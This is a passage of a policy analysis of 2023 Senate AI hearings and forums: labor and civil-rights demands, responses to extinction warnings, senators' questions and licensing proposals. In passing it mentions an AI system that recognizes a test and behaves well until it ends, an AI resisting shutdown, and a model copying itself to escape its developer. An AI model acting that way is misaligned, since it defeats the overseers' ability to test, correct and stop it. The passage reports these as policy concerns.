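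Bonnie Castillo, the executive director of National Nurses United, made the most demanding requests. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Castillo (2023) described a program used by hundreds of hospitals to identify patients at high risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Outside researchers found that it had missed more than 67 percent of cases. At a hospital in Michigan, an automated patient-handoff system failed to pass on basic facts such as a positive Covid test. Castillo's weakest example was at least four deaths in the veterans' health system linked to errors in electronic health records, because such errors can occur in software that doesn't use AI.

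Castillo wanted Congress to apply the precautionary principle, the public-health rule of taking precautions against a threat even before science has fully established cause and effect. Developers and hospitals would have to prove that a system was safe and effective for a particular group of patients before using it on them. Both would be liable if it hurt someone. Nurses would have a legal right to override the software, to bargain over whether their hospital adopted it, and to be free from discipline based on AI surveillance.

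She did not think the right to override was enough by itself. Hospitals and software companies were already using it to argue that clinicians were liable for any harm, while limiting clinicians' ability to understand the product. A nurse could therefore take the blame for a decision they had little control over.

Schumer told the workforce forum that workers should be "front and center in the development and deployment of AI" (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023). This was close to what Shuler had asked for in September, but it did not commit the Senate to anything.

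### What the civil-rights groups wanted

Maya Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations. She attended the first forum and testified two weeks later at a Senate Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections. In the coalition's October statement, *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), she wrote of "the real pain, unchecked, that it [AI] can cause real people", and gave race and gender discrimination and disinformation as examples. She wanted Congress to pass comprehensive legislation because she saw the executive order as only a start.

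Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, based his case at the elections forum on a lawsuit. Before the 2020 election, two men spent about $1,000 on 85,000 robocalls, most of them to Black Americans, to scare people out of voting by mail. The recording falsely warned that police, debt collectors and officials enforcing vaccination would use voters' personal information. Hewitt's organization sued, and a federal court ruled that the men had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act.

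Hewitt (2023), in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, argued that AI would make the same scheme cheaper and more precise. The two men had used zip codes to find Black voters. Their successors could buy lists of individuals for as little as 8 cents a name, use software to refine them, and clone the voice of someone the voters trusted. He asked for five things:

- a ban on discrimination that explicitly covers algorithms;
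- assessments for bias both before and after a system goes into use;
- a duty of care that makes developers and deployers liable for unsafe products;
- disclosure of when, how and why someone is using AI;
- a rule against training AI on people's data without their consent.

Hewitt also wanted individuals and organizations to be able to enforce their own rights, since no government could bring every case. He told Miller he pictured the assessments as something like an environmental impact review.

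Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagreed with him at the same forum. She told Miller that in cases of voter intimidation, a bad actor misuses a technology and existing laws still apply. The robocall case gives both of them some support. A court found the men liable under laws from 1871 and 1965, but it didn't rule until March 2023, more than two years after the election.

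A bias assessment wouldn't have stopped the robocalls either, because the callers were discriminating on purpose. Hewitt's separate demand that AI services refuse to generate election misinformation would help more, although someone with a private copy of an open-source model could get around it.

At the forum on high-impact uses, Dominique Harrison told Miller that banks' lending algorithms "are not as fair as they could and should be" and that banks had little obligation to look for fairer ones. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, said that some products, such as software that screens job applicants by analyzing video of them, may not work for anyone. He suggested minimum performance standards for products used in important decisions. These would catch a problem that Hewitt's assessments might miss, because a product that is equally useless for everyone could pass a test for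 bias.

### How they answered the extinction warning

Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, criticized the premise of the eighth forum. She noted that research had already documented harms from AI, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil-rights abuses in policing. She argued that claims about an uncontrollable superintelligence were unprovable and unfalsifiable, and that such scenarios "should not distract Congress from putting in place legislative controls" on existing harms. She accepted that a doomsday scenario was a risk lawmakers should consider, but she didn't think it needed its own kind of regulation. In her view, the tests, disclosures and human oversight that protect people from a biased algorithm would also help reveal new dangers.

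Haven contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. She wrote that politicians in the last century were right to fear a nuclear apocalypse because they had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people and societies. But much of that evidence came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a government that waited for equally clear evidence about AI would have to wait for a catastrophe.

Her complaint about unfalsifiable claims is also stronger against predictions of a machine takeover than against warnings about misuse. She welcomed experiments on whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons, and thought disclosing training data could help developers leave out instructions for chemical weapons.

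By contrast, the *AI Insight Forum Statement* from Bell's group, Fidutam, called AGI a possible doomsday scenario that was becoming more plausible as computer hardware improved. Fidutam consulted Tegmark's Future of Life Institute on long-term safeguards. It also worried that people would gain unregulated access to large models and release dangerous systems online. It argued that the fight between advocates for near-term justice and advocates for long-term safety had given Congress "a false choice". Bell told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball into existential, large-scale risks", which was a reason to start addressing them now.

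That argument works fairly well for disinformation, which could damage a democracy's ability to respond to anything else. Fidutam wrote that solving such problems would "invariably" support human-aligned AI, but it is harder to see how fixing biased predictive policing would help anyone control a superhuman machine. Fidutam also criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that had funded much of the work on long-term AI risk. It accused the movement of diverting support from groups working on algorithmic injustice, and some of its leading figures of ties to racism. So Bell took the extinction warning seriously but distrusted many of the people giving it.

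Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, neither argued that extinction was likely nor dismissed it. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Cummings (2023) asked how society could prepare for "large-scale risks and doomsday scenarios before they arise". Most of her statement was about the psychological harm that biased algorithms do, and she proposed audits to look for it with help from the affected communities. Near the end she listed "the apocalyptic imagination, and fantasies of cataclysmic destruction" as parts of a "doomsday script", which could mean that she saw the fear itself as one of the harms.

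Amanda Ballantyne's view is unknown because her statement is among those missing from the U.S. Senate page. Shuler's speeches can't replace it because, although the two women worked for the same federation, they attended different forums.

Salaam, Castillo and Hewitt did not mention extinction in their statements. Hewitt wrote, "The problems of AI are here", referring to threats to voters. Their statements are weak evidence of what they thought about extinction warnings, because the hosts had asked them about jobs and elections. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers came a little closer after the first forum when, according to the union, she said that AI raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind", but that phrase is too vague to count as a warning of extinction.

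Vice President Kamala Harris used the word "existential" differently, to include AI threats that do not endanger the human species. The New York Times reported her speech in November 2023 under the headline "Harris Warns That the 'Existential Threats' of A.I. Are Already Here". Wiley supported the speech and told the paper that it was a "counterweight" to technology companies and others who played down the risks, according to Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Raises Civil Rights Concerns to Biden-Harris Administration over Harmful A.I* (2023).

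### Where their demands met the safety researchers'

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Wiley called them a first step and asked for "real oversight, transparency and accountability", according to Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023). Shuler replied that "robust guardrails" had to accompany the technology into workplaces and homes. The safety researchers, who wanted binding rules too, had no more faith in promises. There were other similarities:

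| Demand | Labor and civil-rights participants | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before use | Castillo: developers and hospitals must prove it for each group of patients | Russell: developers must prove it before release |
| Outside checks | Castillo objected that nobody had to validate medical AI externally; Cummings wanted audits involving affected communities | Bengio and Tegmark: independent audits |
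| Liability | Hewitt: a duty of care for developers and deployers | Arnold: strict liability for the gravest harms |
| Power to stop a system | Haven: don't use a system that proves unsafe or violates civil rights | Russell: compulsory recall; Bengio: a regulator's off-switch |
| A capable regulator | Salaam: more capacity for existing agencies | Russell, Bengio, Bourgon and Tegmark: a federal body for advanced AI |

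Haven pointed out one of these overlaps herself, calling the option not to use AI an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about its existential threat.

Castillo, a nurse, and Russell, a computer scientist, held the most similar positions. Both thought that whoever wants to use a risky system should have to prove it safe, and that uncertainty was a reason to wait. Castillo applied this rule to one hospital's software and Russell to machines that might outthink everyone, but a senator who accepted it from Castillo would need a reason to reject it from Russell.

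Castillo's evidence was also relevant to Bengio's fear that people might gradually lose control by handing decisions to AI because it was cheaper. She described hospitals doing something like this to cut labor costs, while the nurses who were supposed to supervise the software came under pressure to follow it. Neither witness mentioned the other's concern. Her account doesn't show that this leads to catastrophe, but it gives good reason to doubt that keeping a human in the loop, which Haven also recommended, will protect anyone if that human isn't free to disagree with the software.

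Civil-liberties groups and a union also raised concerns about military uses of AI, at a forum with no safety researchers. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller that enforceable safeguards for national security AI had "barely taken shape". The Brennan Center for Justice listed the exemptions for defense and intelligence agencies in a federal law and the October executive order. Matthew Biggs, who led a union of professional and technical engineers, wanted humans involved in every decision about national and homeland security. Russell's narrower proposal, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, came from a similar worry.

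Despite these similarities, collective bargaining was a central demand for the unions, and none of the safety researchers asked for it. Salaam, Castillo and Hewitt did not ask the government to register large purchases of computing power. Each side's main remedy would leave much of the other's problem unaddressed, though a single law could include both remedies. In 2024 Blumenthal said that his licensing framework would also make AI companies liable when their products violate civil rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

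### Where they conflicted

The most obvious conflict was over how Congress should spend its time. Just before the eighth forum, Axios reported that it often heard doomsday scenarios described as a distraction from more common or short-term risks, or as a scare tactic to protect large companies. After the second forum, the digital-rights group Access Now had asked for more seats for human-rights organizations and for policy centered on "existing harms".

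Haven argued that nothing about AI's existential threat justified lawmakers' "undivided attention". But the five safety researchers hadn't asked for that. Russell put current problems first in his July program, and Bengio treated discrimination as a failure of alignment. A stronger form of her objection is that Congress may pass only one AI law, or none, and that every hour spent on superintelligence leaves less time for hiring software. That is a fair worry, but how much time superintelligence deserves depends on the odds of extinction, and if they were even 1 percent, a two-hour Senate meeting would not be too much.

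The argument over evidence went deeper. Haven wanted policy to rest on documented harm, and she made much the same complaint about the warnings as Martin Casado, although Casado wanted less regulation and she wanted more. The safety researchers relied heavily on reasoning about machines that didn't yet exist. Castillo's precautionary principle doesn't fit neatly on Haven's side, because it asks regulators to act before the evidence is complete. (Castillo did have actual patients to point to, which Bourgon did not.)

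Haven and Bourgon also disagreed about whether familiar remedies would work. Bourgon told the forum that general AI needed a new playbook, while Haven thought testing and impact assessments would carry over from one kind of danger to another. She was probably right about pathogens, since a test can show whether a model gives dangerous instructions. Her approach is less convincing for a system that can recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

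Haven asked who would decide what society's values were, since Bengio had included them in his definition of alignment. The technical researchers mostly left this question open. A system can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve a malicious government or put profit ahead of democracy. Haven wanted Congress to require developers to consult the public throughout a system's life, even if this sometimes meant putting business interests second.

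### What they have said since

The unions now talk about AI in more alarming terms, though still mostly about jobs and power. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched a national agenda for "worker-centered" AI, in which it warned of the mass job losses that many AI leaders had predicted, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Lorena Gonzalez, a California labor leader, said at the time that unregulated AI was "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", the AFL-CIO reported. She did not explain in that remark how AI would threaten humanity.

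In April 2026, Shuler called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous" at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, which Axios covered in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Safety researchers could have used the same words, but *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, from the senator's office, shows that Shuler described AI there as a workers' issue. The same article cites a warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs from Dario Amodei, who had testified to senators about bioweapons in 2023.

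At the National Press Club in 2026, Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" (National Press Club, *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*). She added, "It is a right now issue" (Broadband Breakfast, *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*). Her examples included systems that track workers' movements and penalize them for time away from a task. In June, leaders of the federation's 65 unions pressed possible presidential candidates for significant regulation (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

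National Nurses United has gone further than most unions. In 2024 it asked for mandatory testing and approval of new technology before it reaches the market, with a regulator monitoring it afterward, which amounts to licensing for health care technology. The same year it called for "an immediate pause" on introducing AI in health care settings. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes striking New York nurses with signs that read "Ask for a real nurse". By July 2026 the union was also demanding a moratorium on data centers in North Carolina (National Nurses United, 2026). Such a moratorium could slow AI development generally, as the signers of the March 2023 letter wanted, but the nurses' stated reasons were about patients and their own professional judgment.

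The two sides have formally allied at least once. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups led a letter asking Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation. They warned about discrimination and threats to workers' rights, and the letter's signers included the teachers' union and the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), Tegmark's Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The institute risked little by signing late, but it did publicly commit to supporting labor's demands.

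## Whether senators took up extinction as a subject

All three witnesses at the July 25 hearing had warned of catastrophe. Senators asked them about 18 subjects, three of which concerned catastrophic risk, and Richard Blumenthal raised all three. In December, Schumer devoted a forum to "doomsday scenarios" and asked every guest for the odds of disaster, but only two senators besides the four hosts came. The senators who took the warning seriously mostly recast it as an issue Congress already knew how to handle, such as jobs, elections, product recalls or research funding.

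### The "worst fear" exchange

Blumenthal said at the start of the May 16 hearing that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was AI putting millions of people out of work. In his first round of questions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he reminded Sam Altman that Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was.

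Altman's sentence is hard to read as a comment on employment. Still, the question was open-ended, and Altman could easily have corrected the questioner. Instead, he talked about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. IBM's Christina Montgomery then described her company's training courses.

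Gary Marcus objected, although he thought AGI might be 50 years away. After giving his own view on jobs, he said that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment, that Altman had never told the senators what it was, and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal asked Altman if he cared to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in a lot of ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added. Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's and IBM's example in talking to Congress. Josh Hawley, who spoke next, asked about language models that can predict public opinion.

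Blumenthal partly missed the warning he was reading aloud, but he had chosen to put the quotation into a public record, and he asked an open question about it. Altman then had two chances to explain how AI could threaten humanity's existence and took neither. Within a few minutes the subject had gone from the end of humanity to unemployment to unspecified harm, and Altman was at least as responsible for this as Blumenthal. Two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, so he was willing to use the word in public, though perhaps less willing to say it under oath to people who might regulate him.

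Dick Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chair, soon repeated Altman's vague phrase "quite wrong" as an example of language that was hard to forget. In July, Bengio quoted the remark to the same subcommittee, but as "terribly wrong".

Near the end of the May hearing, Marcus told senators that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks. He thought this was appropriate, but he wanted them to discuss the dangers of more capable systems too. Blumenthal replied that these might be closer than many people appreciated. Hawley then read out a list of harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, loss of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. Although he had begun the morning by wondering whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or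 the atom bomb, nothing on his list was close to human extinction. The list was still quite a fair summary of what the witnesses had told him.

Two other senators came closer to taking up extinction. John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, but only as a premise for a question about regulation. Mazie Hirono said that AGI could bring "major harms" and asked what rules it would need. Neither senator asked how AI might cause these harms.

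### What senators asked on July 25

The July hearing is a better test because this time the witnesses weren't reticent. Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all described the danger in written testimony, and Blumenthal had read it. In his opening statement he said they had provided "objective, fact-based views" of the risks, including "potentially even human extinction". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he was the only person who said "extinction" aloud that afternoon. The witnesses spoke of rogue AI, threats to humanity and losing power over machines. But the next time Blumenthal used the word, he said that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs", which he again called a nightmare.

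Each of the 18 subjects is credited to the first senator who asked the witnesses about it after the opening statements. The count excludes follow-up questions on the same subject, remarks that contained no question or request, and open invitations to comment on anything. A subject is classed as catastrophic if the senator's own question referred to loss of control or to weapons that could cause mass casualties, regardless of how the witnesses replied.

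| Senator | New subjects | Total | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Elections; citizens' right to sue; superhuman AI; foreign rivals and allies; "safety brakes"; incident reports; qualifications for testers; open-source models | 8 | 3 |
| Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic and corporate control; chips, China and Taiwan; Kenyan contractors; payment for personal data | 4 | 0 |
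| Klobuchar | Voice-cloning scams; rights over one's name, image and voice; researchers' access to social media data | 3 | 0 |
| Blackburn | Privacy; whether the industry can regulate itself; musicians and other creative workers | 3 | 0 |
| Ossoff | None (listed as present but did not speak) | 0 | 0 |
| All five | | 18 | 3 |

Blumenthal asked all of the hearing's questions about catastrophe. They covered superhuman AI, safety brakes and, in connection with biological weapons, the qualifications of testers.

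Other ways of counting give similar results. If Google's ownership were separated from its search engine, Chinese components from an invasion of Taiwan, music playlists from copied songs, and safety brakes from Auto-GPT (a program that lets a chatbot take actions on the internet), four of 22 subjects would be catastrophic, about the same share. A broader definition might include incident reports and open-source models, for five out of 18. Blumenthal raised both of those too, although his example of open-source misuse was sexual images, and it was Bengio who brought up bioweapons and nuclear bombs in reply.

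Blumenthal also had the most time. As chair he took four turns, and Hawley took three, while Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn had one seven-minute turn each. With only seven minutes, a senator could reasonably leave rogue AI to the chair. Klobuchar had been hearing from small banks about criminals who imitate a customer's granddaughter on the phone. Blackburn, from Tennessee, said the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist she was building 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Constituents had brought them these problems, and none had yet been affected by rogue AI.

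Hawley never asked about catastrophe, though he had plenty of time. He turned Amodei's recommendation about securing the supply chain into a discussion of American dependence on Taiwan. In his last turn, he asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Amodei answered that without restraints on AI by about 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time." Hawley thanked the witnesses and asked whether AI companies should have to pay Americans for the use of their personal data.

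He did have a large-scale fear of his own, which prompted his questions about Google. In his opening statement, he said "the true nightmare" would be a world where one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments unto themselves. Breaking up those corporations, however, would not address the risk of an AI that nobody controls.

### How Blumenthal asked about catastrophe

Blumenthal began with Russell's story about humanity ignoring an email from aliens and said that the email was really "a siren blaring". He then asked about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focused the attention of Congress like an election. He didn't ask about superhuman AI until his second turn, after every other senator who spoke had taken a turn.

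When Blumenthal did raise the subject, he was more alarmed than the witnesses. He imagined an AI deciding on its own to create a pandemic virus, stop Joe Biden from being the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. He mistakenly thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei expected truly autonomous models to take longer than that, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio allowed for a couple of decades, and Russell gave no date. When Blumenthal asked about Auto-GPT, Amodei said such systems weren't very effective yet and that he saw no particularly high danger in them, although he found the direction "quite concerning".

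Blumenthal wouldn't have exaggerated the warning if he had set it aside. He looked for familiar tools to deal with it. Like Hawley, he had been a state attorney general, and he talked like one. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat", accident reports like those in aviation, recalls that consumers would obey, and AI's equivalent of air bags and seat belts. He also asked whether the law should require what Microsoft called safety brakes, a means of shutting a system down.

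This turned an abstract fear into something legislators could act on. A legislator can't do much about how to keep power forever over more capable machines, but can write a rule about reporting accidents. However, accident reports and recalls work by learning from the first failure, and the witnesses were worried about a failure that might leave no chance to learn from it. Blumenthal had partly allowed for this in his opening statement, where he asked for an agency that would also fund research into countermeasures, including against an AI system designed to resist being switched off.

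### The idea of a pause

The six-month pause that Bengio, Russell and thousands of others had requested in March got less consideration. Hawley took it most seriously. In May he asked each witness whether the signers were right. Montgomery said that companies should prioritize ethics and responsible technology instead of pausing. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards, and she replied that she wasn't sure how practical it was. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred standards that a model would have to meet. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

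Blumenthal and Cory Booker rejected a pause. Blumenthal said that adversaries were moving ahead and compared a flat stop to "sticking our head in the sand". Booker said that "nobody's pausing" and that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that it was unrealistic.

In July, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Bengio and Russell were testifying, but he went on to ask about foreign competitors without inviting them to defend the letter calling for a pause. Neither had asked for one in his opening statement.

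Booker's objection is strange for a legislator, because no body existed to license AI models in 2023 either, and senators at the same hearing were discussing whether to create one. The concern about adversaries is more serious, since the United States could lose its lead if only American companies obeyed a pause. But Russell, who had just been to China, told Blumenthal in July that people slightly overstated the threat it currently posed, because its developers had mostly been building inferior copies of American systems. A six-month pause might therefore have hurt the United States less than Blumenthal feared, though he never asked how much of its lead the country could afford to lose.

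### The doomsday forum

Schumer divided the eighth forum, on December 6, into an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. In his opening remarks, he said he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and to consider "what guardrails, if any" they called for. He raised several questions that safety researchers might have chosen: how advanced systems would interact as people supervised them less, how many more breakthroughs stood between ChatGPT and superintelligence, and whether other countries would slow the development of AGI if the United States did.

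Schumer also asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, which he found clumsy. He said AI was not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering "in the majority of applications". That is true, but nobody had warned that most applications would be deadly. The May statement on extinction had relied on a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and Bengio had talked about nuclear bombs in July. Schumer may only have been tired of the metaphors, but if the guests complied, the safety researchers would lose their most familiar way of explaining why a rare disaster could justify strict rules.

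According to Miller, Schumer then gave each of the seventeen guests at most thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" (presumably the chance that things go well) for AGI. Some of those present found it "surreal" that anyone was discussing p(doom) in the Senate.

Three guests described their answers to Miller:

- Malo Bourgon gave a figure somewhere in the double digits but saw little use in an exact number. Whether the risk was "a coin flip, or two heads in a row, or Russian Roulette", he thought it was unacceptably high. Those correspond to 50, 25 and about 17 percent.
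- Stuart Russell rejected the question. He said that doom was "a decision problem" and not a probability, because people were deciding what would happen and not forecasting the weather.
- Hodan Omaar gave no number either. She put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Russell had a point, because the odds depend on what governments do, but decision-makers still need a probability for each option. Schumer might have learned more by asking for the risk if Congress did nothing and the risk if it did what the guest recommended. Bengio's hundredfold estimate in July, however shaky, was a comparison of this kind. Schumer's version of the question also left a lot undefined. In his opening remarks, he treated AGI and "super-intelligent AI" as the same thing and spoke of a "digital god", which not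 every guest would have had in mind.

The guests then argued about whether AGI was the right doomsday scenario to fear. Okezue Bell told Miller that this was among the most contentious topics, more so than whether anyone could build AGI, which many guests thought would happen very soon. Several argued that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* instead describes some guests as convinced of the threat from AGI and others as doubtful that it would arrive soon. Both accounts could be right, since the seventeen guests may have disagreed about both questions. The guests also discussed deepfakes and competition with China, and some told Miller they would have liked more time for solutions.

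Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He didn't name them. He may have meant Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who wrote in his statement that current systems posed no imminent concern, but he is very unlikely to have meant Bourgon. Young told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. This was close to what Amodei had requested in July, and it was probably the most useful response from any of the hosts that day.

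### Schumer's closing remarks

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

1. AI has enormous potential and also poses both immediate and long-term risks.
2. Competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer and more secure, but only if leading developers take "a more modular and open approach".
3. The government must create and enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom, covering bias and disinformation as well as the long-term risks.
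4. Research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk", and the federal government should help it happen in the United States and happen quickly.

The guests can't all have agreed with the second point. Bengio had told senators in July that governments should stop companies from releasing more of their large trained models. Martin Casado and Andrew Ng, who defended open-source software at the same forum, would have been much happier with it. Schumer had listed the pros and cons of open models as a question for discussion in his published opening remarks. Two hours later, he presented one side's answer as a point of agreement.

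In his fourth point, by contrast, the Senate majority leader endorsed the safety researchers' view of the problem in their own vocabulary and gave the government a role in solving it. But he chose the solution that was easiest to accept, more research, which almost nobody at the table opposed and which would require nothing of OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz. His closing did not mention the demands that had divided the guests, which were licensing, a regulator's power to halt a project, and making developers prove that their systems were safe.

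A week earlier, after the seventh forum, Schumer had told reporters that AI and elections would be one of his highest legislative priorities. He said nothing similar about existential risk in his closing remarks.

### How many senators came

More than 65 senators attended the first forum in September. Six attended at least part of the eighth: the four hosts, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. It would be easy to conclude that senators didn't care about doomsday, but Miller's figures for the other forums make this much less convincing:

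| Forum | Senators who attended at least part |
|---|---|
| First, September 13 | More than 65 |
| Second, October 24 | No full list; a reporter saw at least three besides the hosts |
| Third and fourth, November 1 | No list |
| Fifth and sixth, November 8 | 11 besides the hosts, across both forums |
| Seventh, November 29 | 5 besides the hosts |
| Eighth, December 6 | 2 besides the hosts |
| Ninth, December 6 | 5 besides the hosts |

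Attendance had already fallen sharply before the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios. The copyright forum the week before drew five extra senators, as did the national security forum later on December 6. The doomsday forum drew three fewer than either, a gap that a few scheduling conflicts could easily explain.

Unlike the later forums, the first offered novelty and guests such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected "a nothingburger" but learned a lot. Fatigue probably also reduced attendance at the other eight forums, which the hosts held in just over six weeks. Attendance fell between hearings too. Thirteen senators came to hear Altman in May, including four who weren't on the subcommittee, and five came in July, when Blumenthal noted that many colleagues were still flying back to Washington.

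Axios reported that Congress was also balancing dozens of other priorities in December while partisan disagreements held up major spending packages. Leaders of the armed services committees released their agreement on the annual defense bill the day after the forums, according to the law firm Akin's *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums*. This workload helps explain why so few senators came on December 6, but not why more of them chose the national security forum over the doomsday forum, since both took place that day.

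Miller also reports that the room for the eighth forum was more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staffers. Staffers draft bills and brief senators, so their turnout is some evidence that Senate offices were interested, even if the senators themselves were absent.

Bengio and Russell made their case in person at the July hearing and the eighth forum, but few senators were there to hear it. Five attended the hearing and six others attended the forum, so at most 11 of the 100 senators heard them at those sessions. Many more attended the first forum, where, according to Schumer, someone mentioned doomsday scenarios. But Miller's list of the topics discussed that day covers elections, high-risk uses, jobs, national security and privacy.

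### Adopted, translated or set aside

Blumenthal and Schumer are best described as translating the warning into familiar kinds of policy. Blumenthal accepted that AI might escape human control and asked for the kinds of protection that the government already provides against unsafe cars and aircraft. Schumer accepted the phrase "existential risk" and offered research in response. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn set the subject aside in July, whatever they thought of it privately. The hearings and forums don't provide enough evidence to tell how most other senators treated the warning.

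Part of Blumenthal's record supports a stronger reading. He called for research into countermeasures against a machine that resists being switched off. That proposal has no counterpart in debates about jobs or elections, and it makes sense only if he accepted the danger more or less as Russell described it. He had also discussed the subject privately with Altman and Amodei. If he kept asking about loss of control at hearings where the witnesses hadn't brought it up, it would be fair to say he had fully adopted the warning.

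Written questions could also show whether senators took up extinction. The printed record of the May hearing includes questions from Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis. Blumenthal kept the July hearing's record open for two weeks and said he might have questions himself, but the printed volume lists none from anyone.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what senators said at the eighth forum. The published remarks are all Schumer's, and the guests who spoke to reporters mostly described one another. Many staffers were in the room, so somebody presumably took notes. If the notes show Baldwin, Padilla or the hosts pressing Bengio on how a system might escape control, then Schumer's four points were a poor summary of a more serious discussion. If the senators mostly asked about deepfakes and China, "set aside" would better describe how they treated extinction, even though the forum's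 title included the word "doomsday".

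## Whether powerful AI should need a government license

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested that the government license the most powerful AI models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made a licensing body the first item in their outline for an AI law. Congress never created one, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous. Nearly everyone who advised the Senate in 2023 wanted some regulation of AI, but they disagreed about whether companies should need permission in advance and who should have the power to refuse it.

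### What Altman would have licensed

In his opening statement on May 16, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. If companies needed a license only to release a model, they could still train anything they liked. Requiring a license for development would cover models still in the laboratory, which matters if the danger is that someone steals a model or that it escapes on its own.

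Altman was inconsistent about when safety requirements should apply. He told John Kennedy that models should pass tests before deployment, but he told Hawley that they should pass safety standards "before training". A model can't pass a test before it exists, so he presumably meant that the developer would have to meet the standards. One of his proposed tests was whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. If a regulator checked for this only just before release, the model could already have escaped.

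Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover "the vastness of this game-changing tool". She had seen a fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest and wondered whether OpenAI would count it as harmful. Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the law could require people to label such images. Hirono replied that labeling didn't require an entire licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He said the license was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence.

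Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the amount of computing power that goes into a model, and to lower it as researchers found more efficient algorithms, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

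The first example is far too broad. Gary Marcus had already told the same hearing about an unpublished study in which opinionated chatbots changed users' views, so existing models might have needed licenses after all. The second is much better, but a developer may not know whether a model has a dangerous ability until it has trained and tested it, whereas it knows roughly how much computing power it is about to buy. Computing power is a cruder measure of danger than a list of abilities, as Andrew Ng complained in December, but it is a more practical trigger for a license to train.

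### Graham's two questions

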